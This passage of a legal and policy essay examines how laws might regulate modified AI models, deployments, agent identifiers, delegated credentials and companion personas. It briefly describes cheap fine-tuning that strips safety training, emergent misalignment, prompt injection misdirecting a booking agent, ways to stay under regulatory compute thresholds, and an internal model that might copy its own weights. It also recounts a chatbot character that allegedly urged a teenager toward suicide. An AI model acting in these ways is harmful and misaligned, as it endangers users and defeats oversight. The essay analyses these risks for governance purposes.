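SB 53, which California did enact, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. Mira's model therefore totals 1.21 × 10^26 and Company C's 1.55 × 10^26, so both are frontier models. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or plans to use. On the most natural reading, neither Company B nor Company C is a frontier developer, so neither has a frontier developer's duties. Company A would have to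 publish a new transparency report if it deployed a "substantially modified version" of its own model, a phrase the law does not define.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The Act set no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

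### Changes to a high-risk system

Article 25 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients to treat first, and its criteria don't include compute. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its name on it, makes a "substantial modification" to it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

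This can reverse the order of the two companies. Suppose Company B adapts Mira for a hospital group to rank patients in an emergency department. Company B is now the provider of a high-risk system, although it spent a thirty-fifth of what Company C did. That would be true even if it had made the change by rewriting the system prompt. Company C's general assistant for scientists isn't high-risk, so Article 25 doesn't apply to it.

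*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. It adds that a modification can also affect the original provider. A company that never meant to work in a high-risk field may end up helping a customer comply.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament voted for an amending law on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). That law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

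| Test | Line in this case | Company B (10^24) | Company C (3.5 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, original compute known | 4 × 10^25 | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| European Commission, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Provider |
| BIS, 25% of the original training | 3 × 10^25 | Exempt | Needs a licence to export |
| BIS, 25% of all training | 4 × 10^25 | Exempt | Exempt |
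| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25, costing over $10 million | Derivative | New covered model |
| SB 53 | 10^26 by the developer itself | Frontier model, but not a frontier developer | Frontier model, but not a frontier developer |
| Article 25 | Purpose and compliance | Provider, if Mira ranks emergency patients | Not a provider |

### Effort and behaviour

All the compute tests share a weakness. They measure how much computation went into modifying a model, not how much its behaviour changed. Passing the one-third line with Company A's model would take about 13 trillion tokens of training data, but training it to stop refusing dangerous requests might take only a few million. Even ten million tokens would be less than a millionth of the original training, so any threshold low enough to cover that change would also cover the Welsh student.

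*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a paper on cheaply removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 and another on fine-tuning that weakens safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it. Researchers have also found that training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

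Fine-tuning can also change a model's abilities with little compute, at least in one field. Pistillo and Villalobos compared three families of fine-tuned models with the models they came from. One family, Minerva, had extra training in mathematics. In every case the fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original compute but had a marked effect on some test scores, especially in narrow tasks. Broad ability changed much less. They estimated that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain of about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore proposed that the United States count fine-tuning towards its compute threshold when it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

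By that standard, Company C's training, at 29% of the original, is substantial, and the Commission's one-third threshold looks lenient. But the estimate is too uncertain to settle the right threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that such figures come from experiments designed for other purposes. An average gain of 2% could also include a large gain in a dangerous capability.

As with the export control, the case for using compute is that a company can calculate it before training starts. A test of behaviour would also need an agreed set of dangerous abilities and someone to pay for the testing, and thousands of small modifiers would have to take it just to learn that the law didn't apply to them. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but wants a condition that is simple to check because so many companies have to do so.

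This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must notify a regulator, but it doesn't show that everyone below the threshold is harmless. The Commission partly concedes this, since its criterion is a significant change in the model and the one-third figure is only an indicator. Someone who removed a model's safeguards with a tiny amount of training could in principle still become its provider, though people who modify models with so little compute have little reason to check anything except the one-third figure.

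A second trigger, the deliberate removal of safeguards at any level of compute, could cover the worst of this gap. People who train a model to ignore its safeguards generally know before they start that they are doing so. This trigger would not cover the Welsh student. It would also miss cases where safeguards are removed by accident, and it would be hard to enforce against anonymous users of published weights.

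### Ways round the thresholds

Large modifiers can also deliberately stay below the threshold. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct that saves money and obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, which gives companies a motive to avoid its requirements.

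One way to stay under the one-third line is to split the training among several companies. Three companies in succession could each add 3.6 × 10^25 operations to Company A's model, together almost doubling its training, without any of them passing the line. The Commission's section on modifiers doesn't explain whether to add successive changes together. The BIS limit applied to all training added to the published model, so splitting would have helped less, unless one of the companies published its version and so restarted the count.

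Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers without changing the teacher's weights. Under the BIS rule described in the previous section, a secret teacher's training could count towards the student's total. The European Commission expressly excludes the teacher's training but counts the computing used to produce any answers that aren't publicly accessible, including discarded ones. If a developer generates 100 such answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. A student whose own training took 10^24 operations would stay below the EU's 10^25 threshold unless producing the answers took at least nine times as much computing.

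The simplest way to avoid a limit on fine-tuning is to use a prompt instead. Company B could write a long system prompt that describes Mira's warmth, her memory for birthdays and her habit of agreeing with people. This uses no training compute, so a compute test would not detect the change, even if users couldn't tell the prompted Mira from the fine-tuned one. Yew and colleagues describe a similar case from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities but were not technically genetically modified.

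Most companies that choose prompting do so because it is quicker and cheaper than training, not to avoid rules, but the legal effect is the same whatever their motive. A company can also leave the weights unchanged and have the model use more compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can typically replace about 99% of the training compute. They want thresholds to take this into account, but a modifier can't easily know in advance how much compute its users will spend on each answer.

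A prompt can't easily give a model knowledge that it lacks, and a model behind an API still has its provider's filters. Within those limits, prompting can make changes that a rule about modified models will miss but a rule about modified systems can catch. Article 25 can apply to a new prompt because the prompt is part of the system.

### Who should answer for a modification

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI set out three ways to deal with people who modify other companies' models. They count both fine-tuning and scaffolding, meaning software built around a model, as modification.

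A government could regulate the modifiers directly, for example by making them test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on whoever chose the change and knows what it was for. Company C, with a $40 million training budget and a full copy of the weights, could meet these duties, but many other modifiers could not. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, and some don't know enough about the original model to judge the effects of their changes. Williams and colleagues would therefore restrict any such duties to the modifiers most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

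A government could instead require Company A to guard against what others may do with its model. How well this works depends on how Company A releases the model. If customers fine-tune it through an API, Company A can inspect their training data, test the result and refuse to run it. If Company A publishes the weights, it can do little to reduce the risk after release. A strict duty might push developers to forbid harmless modifications, and it would leave the regulator with no direct power over a modifier who got past the safeguards.

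The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how liability law applies to modifiers. Liability can work without a threshold, an advantage that Williams and colleagues don't stress. After someone is hurt, a court can look at what the modification did without asking whether it took a quarter or a third of the original compute. That matters for Mira, whose training falls below every compute threshold in the table. The drawback is that the court acts only after the harm, and the modifier may be anonymous or have no money.

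Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone now, and some duties for original developers wherever governments regulate them. They would impose direct duties on modifiers only if needed. This order makes sense while few modifiers spend as much as Company C, but the European Commission expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. For models with published weights, direct duties may be needed sooner, because the original developer can no longer stop a dangerous change.

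## The case for rules on deployments and running instances

Company B can make Mira dangerous by rewriting the system prompt, without retraining the model. People who want the law to regulate uses of AI start from cases like this because, in their view, a model harms nobody until somebody uses it.

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. *How should AI be regulated?*, a newsletter essay that recounts the analogy, concludes that the law should regulate these machines. Making motor manufacturers responsible for everything their customers build would limit what anyone could invent with motors.

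Company A's file fits the comparison fairly well. The translation tool is correct to write "You can stop taking these tablets" when a cardiologist's letter says so, but the same sentence is dangerous if Mira makes it up. The model also often can't identify who is asking. A company testing its employees and a thief could use the same words to request an email that asks staff to confirm their passwords. The essay also cites "AI safety is not a model property" by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that forcing developers to make models safe would discourage serious criminals, because people keep finding prompts that get past models' refusals.

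Tools make tests of the bare model less informative. On its own, a language model produces text, but with a browser, a payment card and a phone line, it can buy things and call people. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that a regulator certifying an AI system before release would have to foresee every tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use, based on the rules for driving or practising medicine.

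Even people who favour special rules for the largest models accept part of this argument. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on such rules in 2023, noted that discrimination, disinformation and many other harms do not mainly come from the most advanced systems. American state legislators seem to agree. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed state AI bills and found that most of the activity does not regulate how developers build AI systems.

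### High-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are a detailed example of rules on deployments. They apply to systems used for listed purposes, whatever model those systems run on.

Suppose again that Company B adapts Mira to rank patients in a hospital's emergency department. As the provider, Company B must manage the system's risks, check its data, document how it works and build in automatic logging. It must also design the system so that staff can overrule it, and complete a conformity assessment before the hospital uses it. The hospital, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs for at least six months. This division is sensible because Company B controls the software's design and the hospital controls its daily use.

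These duties start in December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

Even then, the high-risk rules would not cover the ordinary Mira app, because they depend on the purpose the provider intends, and Company B intends Mira to be a friend. It does not intend Mira to give advice about heart medicine, although lonely people would predictably ask for it. Company B would have to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but would have none of the duties in the previous paragraphs.

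The EU could add companion apps to the list, but longer lists may not solve the whole problem. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris, who has advised governments on AI risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the uses of a product like ChatGPT and that regulating them one at a time would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He was speaking of the more extreme risks, which he thinks come from the model itself. He is probably right about those, because rules for registered uses would miss people who seek help with a weapon without declaring it.

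Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes a different objection from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that regulating use means checking on everyone's use of everything and ends in "universal surveillance". The post calls this a serious misunderstanding, and it exaggerates what the EU's AI Act does. The Act puts duties on businesses and public bodies that supply or run listed systems, and exempts people who use AI for private purposes. But the objection becomes stronger as legislatures regulate more purposes, and stronger still if the law applies to individual conversations.

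### An identifier for each conversation

A user who knows that Mira is an AI still doesn't know which instance they are dealing with, and neither does a clinic that receives a message from it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a tail number. One instance can go wrong because of what its user told it or because an attacker hijacked it, while the others behave well. A system card can't show which instance went wrong.

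They define an instance roughly as one user's chat session. Its identifier would have two parts, one for the system and one for the session. Company B's software would create the session part whenever someone clicked "new chat". A saved conversation would keep its identifier when the user reloaded it, so any record of trouble would stay with it. If the user asked Mira to answer again and continued from both answers, each branch would get its own identifier, linked to the original. Fine-tuning or replacing the model would change the system part, so Mira would get a new one if Company B swapped models next month, even if users noticed no difference.

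Chan and colleagues suggest that the identifier link, to start with, to the system card, to a database of incidents involving the system, and to any instances that started this one or were started by it. It could also contain the system prompt or the user's identity, but they would include the user's identity only in high-stakes settings and perhaps show it only to the authorities.

The user, a bank or phone company, or another AI agent dealing with the instance would check the ID first, and auditors and regulators could obtain it later. The check is only useful if the ID is protected against someone altering it in transit, forging one in Company B's name, or attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections deal with the first problem and digital signatures with the second. For the third, Chan and colleagues point to existing methods of binding a record to a particular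 piece of content. These protections don't ensure that the information is accurate. Chan and colleagues say that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card, so even a secure ID could have linked to an outdated document.

In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent starts many others, perhaps at several AI companies, to make the calls. The phone company stores each calling agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from those IDs back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might get there anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

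*AICID* (2026) proposes permanent identifiers for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, rather than an ID for each session. Each record names the agent, its base model and version, and the human who operates it. A permanent identifier suits a contributor whose papers people will cite for years, but an investigator could not use it to find which of 10,000 conversations went wrong.

### How a delegated credential works

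Standards bodies have concentrated on the related problem of how an agent proves that somebody allowed it to act. Many people give an agent their own password, so neither the service it logs into nor anyone who later reads the records can tell the agent from the person. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to whoever operates the agents. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, the body behind a widely used login standard, South (2025) likewise distinguishes impersonating a user from acting with that user's delegated authority.

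Suppose Company B has given Mira tools, and a user, Ana, asks it to book a cardiologist. Ana signs in and approves one appointment this month, costing up to €100. Company B's authorisation server, the program that issues credentials, gives Mira a *token*, a short signed file that lists what its holder may do. The token identifies both Ana, who granted the authority, and Mira's agent, which is using it.

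Mira then starts a second agent to do the booking. If Mira passed on its own token, the booking agent would get every permission Mira has, so it needs a narrower one. In the standard procedure, the server receives one token for Ana's authority and another for the booking agent. According to Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization*, the server must validate both, confirm that this agent may act for this person, and apply its policy to the request. It then issues a token that is good for one booking at one clinic and expires in, say, ten minutes. The new token names Ana, the booking agent and Mira, as the agent that started it. Under the technical standard, whoever receives the token should consider only Ana and the booking agent when deciding whether to allow the request, and Mira's name is included only for the record.

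Some newer designs let the parent agent narrow the token without contacting the server. South mentions one called a macaroon. The server holds a secret key *k* and computes a code s₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*), where HMAC is a function that mixes a key with a message and can't feasibly be reversed. Adding a first restriction c₁ gives s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), and adding a second gives s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). If Mira holds s₁, it can add "this clinic only" as c₂ and hand over s₂ with the list of restrictions. The booking agent can add further restrictions but can't remove Mira's, because it would need s₁ and can't work that out from s₂. A server that has *k* checks the token by repeating the calculation and comparing the codes.

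The clinic is a separate organisation and has no reason to accept Company B's tokens directly. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) explains a new standard for this step, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) approved in the summer. The booking agent exchanges its token at Company B's server for a short-lived grant addressed to the clinic's server. The clinic's server checks the grant and issues its own token, which the agent presents with its request. The clinic now knows that Ana authorised the booking and that Company B vouches for the chain.

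| Step | What the credential allows | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ana approves the task | One cardiology appointment this month, up to €100 | Ana authorised Mira's agent |
| Mira starts the booking agent | One booking at one clinic, for ten minutes | The booking agent acts for Ana, through Mira |
| The agent approaches the clinic | A request to the clinic's server for access | Company B vouched for the chain |
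| The clinic takes the booking | That booking only | Ana, the booking agent, the action and the time |

If the clinic wants a €300 deposit, the token doesn't cover it. DeCock describes an early draft for such cases, in which the clinic's system would return a signed description of the exact payment and require a person's approval. The agent would have to pass on the description unaltered, so it could not ask Ana to approve one thing and then do another. In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted a working draft with a similar purpose, which lets a system return a "not yet" response that lists what is missing.

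NIST warns that people will click "allow" without reading if agents ask for approval too often. In a white paper, South prefers limits set in advance, such as Ana's €100 limit, with the agent asking the user only when a request looks unusual.

A valid token proves that Ana gave permission, but not that the agent is doing what she wanted. A web page with hidden instructions could cause the booking agent to pick the wrong specialist, and every signature would still be valid. Withdrawing permission is also a problem, which South calls largely unsolved. If Ana cancels Mira's access, a token that Mira narrowed offline may keep working. Short expiry times and a cap on the number of uses limit the damage.

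Most of this is still being developed. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual proposals pending before a single IETF working group. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, set up groups on agent authentication and payments in April 2026. NIST's project began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists it as still soliciting comments (federal agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI").

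### Too many instances, and no use punishing one

The software gives each of Mira's conversations an identifier when it starts, so nobody has to list them in advance. The law only has to require Company B to do this and specify how long to keep the record. The identifiers won't link all related activity, because a user can paste an old conversation into a new chat or combine answers from two companies' models in a program that neither company can see.

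Punishment is a more serious difficulty. Closing the conversation that gave the bad advice does nothing to the other 9,999, because one conversation doesn't alter the weights they all share. Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty deters an AI agent only if it falls on the agent that did wrong, and that neither a model nor an instance reliably marks out that agent. A cluster of instances may share one goal, or its members may work against each other. (The A-corp, their proposed company run by AI systems, would sign its acts with a similar kind of certificate.)

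An identifier can be useful, however, even if nobody punishes the instance. Investigators can use an aeroplane's tail number to find its maintenance history, which sometimes leads them to a fault in every aircraft of the type. Similarly, Company B could use the identifier to find the conversation, then correct the prompt that all its conversations share. Any penalty would fall on Company B, which has something to lose. This works as long as humans can control what their agents do, an assumption that Arbel and colleagues expect to fail.

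### People who run their own models

When someone downloads Company A's published weights and runs an agent at home, there is no deployer to issue the agent an ID. The law can instead work through the services the agent uses. A bank can refuse a large transfer from an agent without an ID, and a phone company can refuse it a line. Chan and colleagues would begin with such services, where an AI can move money or contact people. They suggest slowing down agents without IDs instead of shutting them out. They also imagine a service that would automatically issue IDs to people who run their own agents, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites.

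An ID issued without checks may not identify anyone. South describes this fault in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. It let any program register itself and receive credentials with no link to a real developer or company, so an investigator who found a valid identifier could not trace it to anyone.

Agents can also avoid the check by passing for people. An agent that moves a cursor and fills in web forms looks much like its user, so the bank may never know to ask for an ID. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let agents sign their web requests to show which platform they come from. Honest operators have a reason to adopt it because websites increasingly block unknown bots, but scammers would do better to keep passing their agents off as people.

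Some harms involve no bank or phone company. If Ana ran a copy of Mira on her own computer and it told her to stop taking her tablets, no third party would have had a chance to ask for identification.

### What the logs reveal about users

Anyone who can use a record to trace an agent can usually trace the person it works for. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after an IETF meeting, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and how doing so affects the people they represent. Someone reading the log could infer from Ana's booking that she probably has a heart problem. An identifier that stays the same across many services would let those services build a profile of her, as cookies do on the web, and a government could order Company B to reveal whose agent it was.

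Some of this is avoidable. Company B could keep the table that matches identifiers to customers separate from the log, and release a name only under a court order. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove that it is allowed to see medical data without revealing whose agent it is, though South says that fitting them into existing standards and legal requirements is still a significant challenge. The law could also require logs of actions, such as payments and bookings, but not of conversations.

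That last compromise suits agents better than companions. Mira's harmful act was something it said, which a log of actions would not show. To find out afterwards what Mira told the user, someone must have kept the conversation, along with the other private things people tell a companion. Letting only the user hold a copy would protect privacy best, but Company B could not then search for other users who received the same advice.

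### Use inside the company, before release

A rule that applies only to released products can miss the period when a developer is the only user of its newest model. Suppose Company A has an unreleased model writing code for its successor, with access to the company's servers. The model could damage the servers or copy its own weights to an outside machine before any rule on products applies. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) argues that rules on models and rules on uses may both fail to address the most distinctive risks of developing frontier AI, and proposes regulating large developers instead.

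Rules on use can cover some of this. The AI Act counts a system as put into service when a company builds it for its own use, so a hiring tool used only internally can still be high-risk. But the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service, and its list of high-risk purposes doesn't include writing software or doing AI research. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

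Credentials and logging are technically easier to set up for agents inside a company than for those outside it. Booth and colleagues limited NIST's project to agents within organisations, where there is more control and visibility, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Company A can give every internal agent its own credential and log everything it touches. But it has no outsider who, like the clinic, checks the credential independently and keeps a separate record. A legislature could provide one by giving an auditor access to the logs.

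A rule that covers internal use would have to define when that use begins, since developers run a model constantly while training and testing it. One workable option is to apply the rule once the model can change something real, such as the company's own code, its servers or a website. The rule would then cover a model with permission to edit the company's software, even if no one planned to sell it, but not the same model answering test questions in a sealed environment.

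## The case for rules on personas

The user in the Mira case trusted a character that had remembered a birthday and asked about work every evening. The user had probably never heard of Company A's weights. The case for rules on personas starts from this kind of trust in a character. People confide in a character, follow its advice and sometimes take it for a human being, and the company that designed it can usually predict this.

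Memory strengthens the effect. Garcia (2025), whose 14-year-old son died after months of conversations with chatbot characters, testified to the US Senate about "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Such a profile builds up over many chats that the user thinks of as one relationship. A model's weights contain no such profile of a new user, and one conversation rarely provides enough material for one.

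A persona can also outlast the model it runs on. Suppose Company B moves Mira to a newer model next month and keeps the name, the manner and the saved chats. The user's trust in Mira carries over, but complaints about the old model don't, and a safety test of the old weights reveals little about the new ones. A rule about Mira would apply before and after the change.

### A persona with its memory and model as one unit

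Contributors to an online discussion of legal personhood for AI have gone further and tried to define a unit that a register could list. One contributor's unit combined a description of the persona, the messages produced under that description, and a specific model. Messages belong to the persona if they appear in the text the model reads or if the model can look them up with a tool. The persona remains the same after a change to the description or the model if it approved the change in advance. The person who began the discussion imagined giving each bundle an identifier in a database, similar to an American company's tax number, which a copy made elsewhere would not have.

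The bundle has an advantage over its parts because it includes a record that an investigator could read. Anyone can type out a description of Mira, and Company A's weights contain no history of interactions with any particular user.

However, Mira's memories differ from one user to another, so the register might need a separate entry for every customer's Mira, which would be too many. Another contributor objected that such bundles are too easy to create, split and delete. A new Mira can be created with a click, without the paperwork and accountable human that founding a company requires. The approval rule is also weak, because Company B could train Mira to approve whatever Company B wanted. Registration might still suit a few long-lived personas that handle money, if a named company had to take responsibility for each one.

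### Companion laws and false licences

California, New York and China already regulate how an AI presents itself, without registering individual characters. They differ in what triggers the duty.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines companion chatbots by what they do. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) gives the definition as an AI system that provides human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Mira fits this definition regardless of its name or the model it runs on. The law places the duty on the operator, defined as whoever makes the platform available to users in California, so Company B must comply.

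If a reasonable person would take Mira for a human, Company B must make clear that Mira isn't one. Company B may let Mira talk to users only if it has published a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Starting in July 2027, it must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

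The exemptions depend more on what a bot can discuss than on whether it is a character. A wizard in a video game is exempt as long as it keeps to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that their classification may depend on subjective judgments, such as whether a customer's repeated exchanges with a chatbot count as "sustained".

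New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, defines the systems it covers by their design. The definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Mira remembers birthdays and asks about work, so it seems to fit the definition closely. But the definition joins the three features with "and", so Company B could argue that Mira falls outside the law once it stops asking how the user feels. California's "capable of" wording is harder to avoid, but it also leaves it unclear whether more general assistants are covered.

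New York requires the operator to tell every user, including adults, that they are "not communicating with a human". Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025), this notice must appear at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and then every three hours as the interaction continues. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that injured users can't sue under the law themselves, unlike in California.

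California's AB 489, also in force since January 2026, addresses AI systems that present themselves as licensed medical providers. The state already prohibited people from using medical titles without a licence, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) that the existing law explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that posed as medical providers. According to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), those prohibitions now bind anyone who "develops or deploys" a system that uses such a title in its "advertising or functionality". The law also forbids terms implying that a licensed human is giving the advice.

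The boards that license health professionals enforce AB 489, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. If Company B renamed its character Nurse Mira and it introduced itself that way in 10,000 conversations, that one character might account for 10,000 violations. Because the law applies to whoever "develops or deploys" the system, Company A could arguably be liable too if its model came up with the title unprompted inside Company B's app.

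China's measures come closest to describing a persona. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the measures cover public services that simulate "human personality traits, thinking patterns and communication styles" to provide sustained emotional interaction. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and put most duties on the service provider. App stores must check that a provider has completed its safety assessment and filings before listing its app.

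Some of the Chinese duties depend on the role a character plays. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members. Parents must be able to block specific characters, so a platform needs its own list of characters it can switch off individually, even though the state keeps no such list. A provider must also submit a safety assessment before launch, on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, and when new technology significantly changes the service. This last requirement could apply if a provider replaced the model behind Mira and kept the name, but users found her noticeably different.

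Fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is what New York could demand for two days of violations. However, the Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), an article in a Chinese university journal, argues that the measures define their key concepts poorly and leave unclear who is regulated. It proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which could matter to a company like Company A. China's internet regulator has also consulted on draft rules for "digital virtual humans". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's commentary, describes these as filling a gap in the rules on how a virtual figure presents a personality.

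| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | A function: the system can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Operator of the platform | In force since January 2026; reports from July 2027 |
| New York companion law | A function: design that simulates a relationship in three listed ways | Operator or provider | In force since 5 November 2025 |
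| California AB 489 | A claim: words implying a health licence | Developer or deployer | In force since January 2026 |
| China's measures | A simulated personality used for emotional interaction; for minors, also the character's role | Service provider, with checks by app stores | In force since 15 July 2026 |

None of these laws clearly prohibits what Mira did. Company B could have displayed every notice, Mira never posed as a nurse, and the user wasn't suicidal. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates China's list of forbidden content into Japanese in full. The list includes content that damages users' health, but its examples are encouraging or glorifying self-harm and suicide. Another article of China's rules requires services that involve health care to also follow the health regulator's rules, but Company B would reply that it sells friendship, not health care. The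 user in hospital would probably have to rely on ordinary liability law.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known attempt to use liability law against a persona involved a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Character.AI is an app for talking to characters. The company supplies some of them, and users make others by typing in a name, a description and a definition. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts the facts as the complaint alleged them, because a court has to accept them as true when it decides whether a case can go forward.

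Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked to chatbot characters presented as a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to characters from Game of Thrones, especially Daenerys Targaryen. The Daenerys character told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without it and felt he had fallen in love. He withdrew from his family and left the basketball team. A human therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suspected that social media was to blame. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would say if he could come home right now. The character urged him to. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

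His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google that October. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let all her other claims proceed.

The defendants mainly argued that the characters' words were speech, which users had a constitutional right to receive. The court agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. They had compared the characters to those in video games. The Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas, and the defendants had not shown that the characters did so in the same way. The court also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in an earlier case whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a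 decision to a language model. It said it was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", but left the question open for later in the case. The court added in a footnote that the chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights of its own.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling a mistake. If higher courts agree, laws restricting what a companion chatbot may discuss will be harder to defend than laws against false medical titles, because the US Constitution gives little protection to misleading commercial claims.

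The court also had to decide whether the app was a product, because Florida's strict liability doesn't apply to services. Courts seldom treat ideas or words as products. The judge therefore held that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of a filter for indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "Uhm". On this view, part of what makes a persona convincing is design and part is expression. The two are hard to separate, since "Uhm" is both a design choice and a line of dialogue.

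Garcia's deception claim also survived. She alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that others used titles like "Psychologist". The court accepted her allegation that her son believed Daenerys was real, but noted that she had not specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed. Under AB 489, a licensing board would not have to prove what a user believed, because using the title is itself the violation.

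The case also involved the model beneath the persona. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to that model, and on that basis the court let her argue that Google had supplied a component of the app. She claimed that the component was defective because of its human-like character.

A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The terms were not public, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026).

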